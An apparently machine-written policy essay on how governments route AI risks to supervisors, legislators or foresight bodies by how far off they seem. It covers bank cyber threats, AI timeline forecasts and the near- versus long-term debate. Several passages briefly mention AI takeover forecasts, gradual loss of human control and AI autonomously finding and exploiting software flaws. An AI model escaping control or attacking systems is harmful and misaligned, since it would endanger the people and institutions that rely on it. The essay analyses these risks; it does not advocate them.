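# Sorting AI risks among institutions by how far off they seem

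## Why governments sort risks by how soon they might arrive

Governments divide risks among several kinds of institution, partly by how soon officials expect the harm. Risks that are already causing losses tend to go to supervisors and inspectors, who apply existing rules. Risks expected within a few years tend to go to ministries, parliaments and regulators, who can write new rules. A foresight unit may study risks that seem decades away and advise on them. Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement because expectations about when its risks will arrive keep changing.

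A *horizon estimate* is a judgment of how long it will be before a risk could cause serious harm. It may be a date, a range or a probability distribution. *Routing* means giving a particular institution responsibility for a risk, here based on the risk's horizon estimate. No single official scheme sets out this practice. The British government's risk registers come fairly close, since they treat sudden emergencies separately from slow-building pressures, but one mostly has to infer routing by date from what institutions do.

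### One threat on three desks

AI-assisted cyberattacks are one example. Attackers look for flaws in software and write code, known as exploits, to take advantage of them. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the newest AI models can now find critical flaws, build working exploits and carry out multi-step attacks on their own. An attacker therefore needs less skill, time and money. Defenders can use the same abilities to find the flaws first.

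The European Central Bank (ECB) treats AI-enabled cybersecurity threats as a matter for the current year. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter of 7 July, Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told the chief executives of the large banks under ECB supervision to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October. She did not ask for a new law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation of December 2022 on the computer systems of financial firms, still applied, and she considered the risks faster and larger in scale but not entirely new. She wanted banks to speed up patching, watch their networks more closely and check on their suppliers in the short term, and to replace old systems and improve recovery over the longer term. By 9 November ECB staff were assessing the plans, according to the ECB's *Written overview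 for the exchange of views* (2026). This approach is *operational compliance*, which means applying existing rules and supervision to present risks through inspection, reporting, incident response and enforcement.

A legislator, by contrast, has to decide whether the law asks enough of developers before they release a model capable of breaking into financial firms. DORA governs the firms' defences, so those requirements have to come from other law. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. At that speed, anyone who began drafting a statute in late 2026 would be writing it for the attackers of 2029 or 2030. *Strategic regulation* means making new laws, standards or regulators for risks that officials expect within a few years.

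A *foresight body* is a unit, committee or panel that studies possible developments years or decades ahead and usually has no power to act on them. A typical product is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which gives British policymakers five scenarios for how AI could develop by 2030 and affect security, geopolitics, the economy and society, so that they can test their assumptions. *AI Scenarios 2030* states near the top that it "is not a statement of policy."

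Foresight staff had noticed attackers' use of AI some time before the ECB set its deadline. In 2024 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, listed ten emerging threats likely to have an impact by 2030. The list, on ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page, puts "Abuse of AI" ninth and attacks on unpatched and out-of-date systems fourth, as a separate item. Two years later Buch treated them as one problem, because banks have to patch security holes faster now that AI finds them faster.

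A *handover* is a transfer of responsibility for a risk from one institution to another when the estimate of how soon it will arrive changes. ENISA listed this threat before the ECB set its deadline, but there is little evidence of a formal handover between them. Buch's references include ENISA's guide to secure design but not its foresight work. It is more likely that the supervisors took up the threat because they could see it for themselves, and that the foresight staff carried on as before.

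The three desks are useful for describing kinds of work, but they would be misleading as a description of how government is organised, because many bodies do the work of more than one. ENISA's *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (2024) opens with a description of the agency that includes EU cyber policy, certification schemes and preparation for future challenges. In Britain, two financial authorities and the finance ministry issued a joint statement on AI and cyber resilience in May 2026. Even Buch's letter, which is ordinary supervision in most respects, ends with a paragraph about quantum computers.

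### Dates, lead times and task lengths

A horizon estimate can be informal. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported for Reuters in October, in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the ECB, feared serious harm to financial markets could come sooner than they had previously thought. A senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months, which is a horizon estimate in the form of a range. Neither the supervisors' old date nor their new one is public, and the report that their estimate had moved relies on three unnamed people familiar with their thinking.

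An institution needs to know both how soon harm might come and the *lead time*, which is the time between deciding to prepare for a risk and having working protection against it. Advances in quantum computing threaten traditional encryption, and Buch told banks that moving to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers may take longer than the AI measures "but must start now". So a more distant threat can need work just as early as a nearer one, if the protection takes long enough to build.

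A third quantity has a confusing name. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. A model with a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. The figure measures ability and does not give a date, so *task-length measure* is a safer name for it. A forecaster may move a predicted date earlier when the figure rises, but only by also making assumptions about how fast it will keep rising and how long a task a damaging attack would require.

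### Reasons for sorting by time

The plainest reason is a shortage of people. AFME, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks, asked the ECB to delay on-site inspections and simulated attacks on banks' systems, and to cancel a questionnaire on IT risk. It argued that all of these take up the time of specialists whom banks need for the AI threat. A trade association has its own reasons for wanting fewer inspections, but the ECB seems to have accepted part of the argument, since Buch's letter moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and left other adjustments to be settled case by case. If two jobs due this year compete for the same team's time, that team is very unlikely to work on a risk that might arrive in 2040. A government that wants somebody to think about that risk has to pay people who don't also have urgent work, such as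 checking patches.

Urgency is also a convenient way to rank risks. At the end of August 2026, Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks that could spread across borders. In the letter, he called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. "Immediate" describes how soon a danger might come rather than how bad it would be, and officials who rank risks by date can give a slower but larger danger low priority.

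Legal mandates also lead governments to sort risks by how soon they might arrive. The *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), from the EU's three supervisory authorities for finance, starts from their mandate to coordinate national authorities and then sets out possible measures in the light of existing legislation. The British statement, by the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, describes frontier models as a "step-change in capability", with cyber skills already beyond those of a skilled practitioner. Yet a note at the end states that it is not intended to introduce new expectations. Supervisors get their powers from statutes, and one that invented new duties for banks because of something it expected in ten years' time would soon face a legal challenge.

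Standards of evidence also differ. Buch could point to weaknesses that her inspectors had already recorded and to the results of a 2024 cyber-resilience stress test. The Government Office for Science needed only scenarios that were "plausible and stretching". This difference makes sense because a scenario that turns out wrong wastes some of readers' time, while a mistaken order to a bank costs money and may harm people who did nothing wrong. An institution therefore needs more proof when it has more power to compel others. Proof usually builds up as a danger gets closer, so sorting risks by evidence mostly produces the same result as sorting them by date. Climate change is the main exception, because strong evidence is available long before much of the damage occurs.

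Finally, governments risk regulating what nobody yet understands. CFG argues that the AI Act took too long, with the technology speeding up in the meantime. It also warns that the Act may be premature and could lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI develops.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, set out the standard version of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harm, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Early in a technology's life, Collingridge wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive.

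A technology gets harder to change for social reasons as much as technical ones. People and institutions adapt to it, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct efforts to control it. This has already begun in finance. According to the ECB, more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI. A broad restriction on AI that would have affected few banks a decade ago would now interfere with fraud detection, credit assessment and customer service.

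The essay *The pacing problem the Collingridge dilemma technological determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The two overlap, but faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. A parliament that could pass a statute in a week would still not know what to prohibit in a technology's early years.

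Sorting risks by date means that institutions with the power to act receive them only after the technology has become hard to change. While a technology is young and easy to change, its risks belong to foresight staff, who have no power to change it. By the time supervisors take over, with the evidence and powers to act, the banks have built their business around the technology. This mismatch is an unintended result of giving distant risks to advisers and present ones to enforcers.

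The severity of this dilemma is debatable. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a dilemma. Collingridge himself did not conclude that control was hopeless, and he favoured decisions that people could correct once they knew more. People also usually know something about a risk in advance. In 2024 ENISA could not have described the attacks of 2026, but it had named both AI abuse and unpatched systems as risks. A bank that patched faster that year would have been safer against human attackers too, so it could justify the work without a reliable estimate of how soon AI attacks would arrive.

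### Planning periods and the "tragedy of the horizon"

Every institution also has a *planning period*, the span of time for which it sets goals and answers for results. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), for example, covers three years. A plan like that can include a danger that staff expect in 2028, but it has no obvious place for one they expect in 2038, however seriously they take it.

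Carney (2015) gave the best-known account of the problem in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a speech about climate change to insurers at Lloyd's of London. He was then governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board. He argued that the catastrophic effects of climate change would fall beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the horizon of authorities, such as central banks, that are bound by their mandates. He said the horizon for monetary policy was about two years, and the horizon for financial stability policy was typically no longer than the outer edge of the credit cycle, about a decade.

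Waiting until the damage falls within those limits would be a mistake. Climate risk depends on cumulative emissions, so each year of delay makes the eventual adjustment more costly. Carney warned that once climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability, "it may already be ...". But he also cautioned that if investors suddenly revalued everything that depends on fossil fuels, the correction could itself destabilise markets.

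Carney could foresee risks more than ten years away, and so could his staff, who had just reviewed what climate change would do to British insurers. A planning period limits what an institution may act on much more than what its people know, and Carney's remedy reflected this. He left climate policy to elected governments, rejected adjusting capital rules to speed up green investment, and proposed that companies publish better information about their emissions so that markets could start pricing in distant losses. Ten years later Thomä, in *Jakob Thomä on… the tragedy of the Tragedy of the Horizons speech*, admired the diagnosis but objected that Carney's vision never went meaningfully beyond measurement. The criticism is fair, though a central banker who accepted the limits of his mandate had few stronger tools to offer.

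For AI, the planning periods don't closely match the three kinds of institution. The British foresight scenarios stop at 2030, one year after the ECB's supervisory plan ends, and a financial stability authority with a ten-year view looks further ahead than either. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, worked on *Cybersecurity scenarios 2035* (2026) from autumn 2024 to spring 2026. It found AI to be a crucial issue in all four scenarios. The report is dated 25 May 2026, six weeks before Buch's letter gave banks until the end of October.

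## How the arrival of AI risks is estimated, and how much the estimates move

Most published AI forecasts estimate when AI will gain an ability, such as writing software without human help, rather than when it will cause harm. An *AI timeline* is a horizon estimate for a stated level of AI capability. Forecasters mainly produce timelines by surveying researchers, pooling predictions on public websites, extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems complete, or modeling how much AI speeds up AI research. The resulting dates differ by decades, and some forecasters have moved their own dates by more than a year within a few months.

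Two forecasts can seem to contradict each other when they are about different events. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes dates for three milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an *automated coder* as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *superhuman AI researcher* milestone is reached roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

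The group uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for the last of these. Others use the term much more loosely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions a February *Nature* article arguing that existing systems already count as AGI.

### Surveys and forecasting websites

In a typical survey, researchers say how likely they think a milestone is by various dates. The survey team draws a probability curve from each person's answers and combines the curves. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of presenters at the top AI conferences this way. Their milestone was the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

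According to Ord's essay, the timelines shortened by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The combined forecast's 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, still ran from years to centuries. The respondents build the technology, which is a good reason to listen to them, but someone who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know what the whole field will achieve in twenty years.

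Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and change it later, and the site combines the results. Over five years, its average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. Five years of that drop reflect the passing of time, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier, which is far more than any planning period in the previous section. Users can respond to news within hours, but they read much of the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests.

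Named experts are just as far apart. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. (A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

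Forecasts have moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once had a median of 2027 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and he helped write *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario. Ord explains that by the time Kokotajlo was writing it, his median was already later and 2027 had become an illustrative early case. Between 2023 and Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier.

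### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasters can estimate when coding will be automated by extrapolating from METR's task-length measure. They need three numbers: the length of task that AI can now complete at a chosen success rate, the time this length takes to double, and the length at which they would call coding automated. They calculate how many doublings it takes to get from the current length to the length they chose, then multiply by the doubling time.

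The AI Futures Project changed two of these numbers in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because METR had revised its trend and newer models had kept up the fast pace. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. He said he made it because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was impressive.

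The threshold is probably the weakest part of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit they don't know what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite length does. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of task length should take less time than the last, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously.

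Another difficulty is that the measure comes from benchmark tasks, which are tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, a common extrapolation of METR's measure gives task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

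A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at four months each would delay the date by only around 20 months. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection implied. If the doubling time is wrong as well as the starting point, this calculation no longer puts a limit on the delay.

### Estimating how far AI speeds up its own development

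By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to work from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so Lifland and colleagues take the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the excess would double every five months, and that uplift would reach 20 when an automated coder arrived. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. His estimates therefore put the automated coder in May 2028.

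The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. An internal Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, while 1.04 gives spring 2030.

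Self-reports of speed are also a doubtful guide to uplift because people's speed can increase more than the value of their work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants reported a median threefold change in their speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work. This may be because programmers use AI to quickly finish many small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. METR also gave tentative reasons to doubt that the changes were as large as participants reported.

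In its August update the group also tried forecasting from AI companies' revenue, and the three methods gave quite similar dates for an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would give, since the same few people choose the inputs each time. Lifland's range was still wide, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that one would not arrive until after October 2070.

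### Eleven months of revisions

The *AI 2027* scenario showed AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February 2026 that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. Progress was slower than in the scenario even as its writers moved their own forecasts earlier, which is consistent because their median forecasts had been later than the scenario's dates.

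| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

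Over eight months, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their date for an automated coder about two years earlier. Estimates moved faster in November. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected AI to advance sooner than his colleagues did, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

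The August dates in these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies did slow development, the milestones could arrive much later without the forecasters having been wrong.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues write that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the November revision more than anything else. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

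METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of its evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

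The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, was not the explanation, but it thought factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025.

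Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even METR's team, which saw this material, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

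Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They reran the model and kept only the simulated histories in which the speed-up reached 1.7. Among those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later again. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

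Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. A model's capability depends on the amount of training compute and on how efficiently its makers use it. If each used to supply half of the growth, and growth in compute stays the same, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

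Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's rough figure for today is ten. Some of Anthropic's staff had suggested 12 in informal polls. METR gave those polls little weight, and a different assumption about experiments would change Cotra's figure a lot, so the match may be partly luck.

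### Doubts about the acceleration

Some critics distrust the circumstances of the report. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says that Anthropic commissioned it and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. He also points out that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

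A company about to sell shares has an interest in appearing to move fast. But the redactions don't fit that motive especially well, because they removed much of what METR found most persuasive. They are a stronger reason to doubt how far anyone else should rely on the number.

The benchmark evidence also has problems. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others are. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, the point at which models score too near the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Two weeks after METR's analysis, its staff members Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

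How fast AI seems to be progressing also depends on which models an observer can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by one jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Most governments, like everyone else outside the company, can't test those models.

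Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an improvement could speed up progress once without making each later improvement come faster.

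Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date of full automation from what happens afterwards. He now thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so he rejects the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, which holds that extra research labour barely helps. But a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and he is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that automation will lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

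Even Mowshowitz, who found METR's result unsurprising, does not go as far as the group's conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An official could reasonably accept that Anthropic has sped up and still doubt the 2027 date, which also requires the speed-up to continue and benchmark gains to carry over to real research.

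### Ord's case for broad distributions

Ord argues that everyone should hold a wide range of timelines rather than a short or a long one. He reasons that well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. His median for "transformative AI" is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years and about a 1 in 5 chance within five years. He loosely defines the term as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

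He uses Kokotajlo's earlier forecast to show how much a single number conceals. It was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the probability by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival |
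|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

The forecast put the chance of arrival during the current term, when supervisors might have little beyond existing rules to work with, at more than one in four. The chance of arrival after January 2037 was nearly as high, and in most governments only a foresight body would be studying those years. An official who heard only the median, 2030, would probably treat the risk as a matter for the next administration and for new legislation. Assigning it to one institution on that basis would have ignored most of the forecast.

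Ord expects ministers to make two mistakes with a range like this. They may pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which is unlikely to happen until the events are imminent or already happening. If a forecaster instead names a single year and it passes without incident, people may dismiss the whole concern.

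Ord's argument is weakened by treating the experts as roughly equal. METR's team had seen evidence that other forecasters had not, and people with better information deserve more weight than an average gives them. The November revision still supports his main point. The AI Futures Project had published wide ranges for its milestones, but they were probably too narrow, since its model assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that METR's figures implied three months later.

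### From the date of a capability to the date of a harm

A government sorting risks needs to know when harm might come, and none of these milestones gives that directly. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including a system with a particular capability, an effect in the physical world, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart. A company may have a capable model for months before releasing it, and an attacker may also need money, equipment or patience to use it dangerously. But the point of no return could pass before any visible damage.

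Some forecasters do give dates for harm. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. That forecast depends on assumptions about what the systems could do, what goals they would pursue, and how well people could control them. An official could disagree with any of these assumptions, so better measurement of capability might not resolve the disagreement.

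AI's abilities also develop unevenly, so the date of a broad milestone may be of little use in estimating when a particular risk will arrive. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra checked in August the predictions she had made in January for 2026. Overall, AI was reaching her test tasks about 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, but she saw no sign that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests, which would need reliability and judgment over a long project.

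A harm that requires only one early-developing ability, such as finding flaws in software, can therefore come well before a major milestone like an automated coder. The ECB wanted banks' plans against AI-enabled attacks by the end of October 2026, although even Kokotajlo, in his August forecast, put the chance of an automated coder arriving by January 2027 at only 10%.

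## What "near-term" and "long-term" stand for in the AI debate

People who argue about AI policy often call a risk "near-term" or "long-term" without giving a date. The label usually reflects how certain or serious they think the risk is, as well as how soon it might arrive. A government that sorts risks by these labels may believe it is sorting by time when it is partly sorting by perceived certainty or seriousness.

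Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that even a single author can define the two terms by different criteria. In a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by time, as those society is already grappling with, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines, also uses certainty as a criterion. Its long-term category covers problems with future AI systems, which it classes as "hypothetical or, at best, uncertain", so by definition nobody could ever have good evidence for a long-term risk.

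### Capability, impact, certainty and extremity

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four dimensions that the labels conflate. *Capability* is how advanced AI has to be for the problem to arise. *Impact* is how far in the future the effects on society fall. *Certainty* is how well people understand the problem, and *extremity* is how large the harm could be. All four are matters of degree. Capability and impact both concern time, while certainty and extremity are closer to reasons someone might choose to work on a problem.

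Present-day systems can have effects that last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether algorithms already in use could make some inequalities irreversible, and how applications that depend on personal data are changing what people expect of privacy. An official who assumes that current technology has only current effects would assign those questions to no one. Dividing risks into near-term and long-term also leaves out the years in between. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years as a way around the Collingridge dilemma, because effects in that period may be close enough to current research to prepare for but not yet entrenched.

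Confusing the dimensions also makes people argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey of experts who did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require superhuman AI to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. If a risk is far off, that may be a good reason to wait, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

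### Three risks on four dimensions

The table places three risks on all four dimensions. The placements are rough, and experts would dispute some of them.

| Risk | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's AI | Immediate for applicants, possibly decades for inequality | High | Limited in each case, larger if it becomes entrenched |
| AI-assisted weapons development | Partly today's AI | From the first successful use | Moderate | Very high |
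| Gradual loss of human control | Today's AI, more so as it improves and spreads | Builds up over years | Low | Very high at the end |

Hiring software is the clearest example of a "near-term" risk, and a regulator can act against an employer whose software discriminates against women. But enforcement against one employer at a time won't show whether many such systems together are entrenching inequality over a generation, a slower harm that the "near-term" label leaves out.

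Weapons development fits these labels much less well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, since somebody has to make the substance and deliver it, and it is harder to say how much AI helps with that. Swoboda and colleagues treat this kind of misuse as one of two main routes by which AI could cause human extinction. People therefore tend to file it under "long-term" with superintelligence, although part of the capability is at least four years old.

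Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, illustrate gradual loss of control with water and electricity networks that rely more and more on AI. They call this "somewhat longer term" than bias. Yet the reliance would grow one contract at a time, and each contract might look sensible to the supervisor who examined it. A foresight body could describe where the process might lead but would have no power over the contracts.

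### Whether distant risks distract from present harm

The best-known complaint about attention to distant risks is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, published a few months after prominent researchers began to warn of extinction. The editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that Price (2023) quotes and criticises in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it considered apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, although it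 accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

AlgorithmWatch is a group that investigates how automated systems affect people. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. They object mainly to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. The result is so large that it outweighs any harm to people alive now, and the comparison leaves out respect for human rights because it can't be counted in the same units. Anyone who sets priorities this way will always rank the distant risk first, even if they promise to work on both.

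This is a serious objection to one school of thought, but many people worry about extinction without making that calculation, often because they expect it to threaten people who are already alive. Loi and colleagues' evidence about resources is also weaker than their philosophical argument. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has put $336 million into AI safety research. This shows that distant risks attract money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or surveillance.

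Another argument for putting present harms first depends entirely on an estimate of how far off general AI is. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recommended in July 2025 that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on urgent risks, because AI with general intelligence seemed remote. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fifteen months later, METR attributed most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement to AI. Anyone who accepted the advice because general intelligence seemed remote would now have to reconsider it. This does not weaken the *Nature* and AlgorithmWatch arguments, which do not depend on a date.

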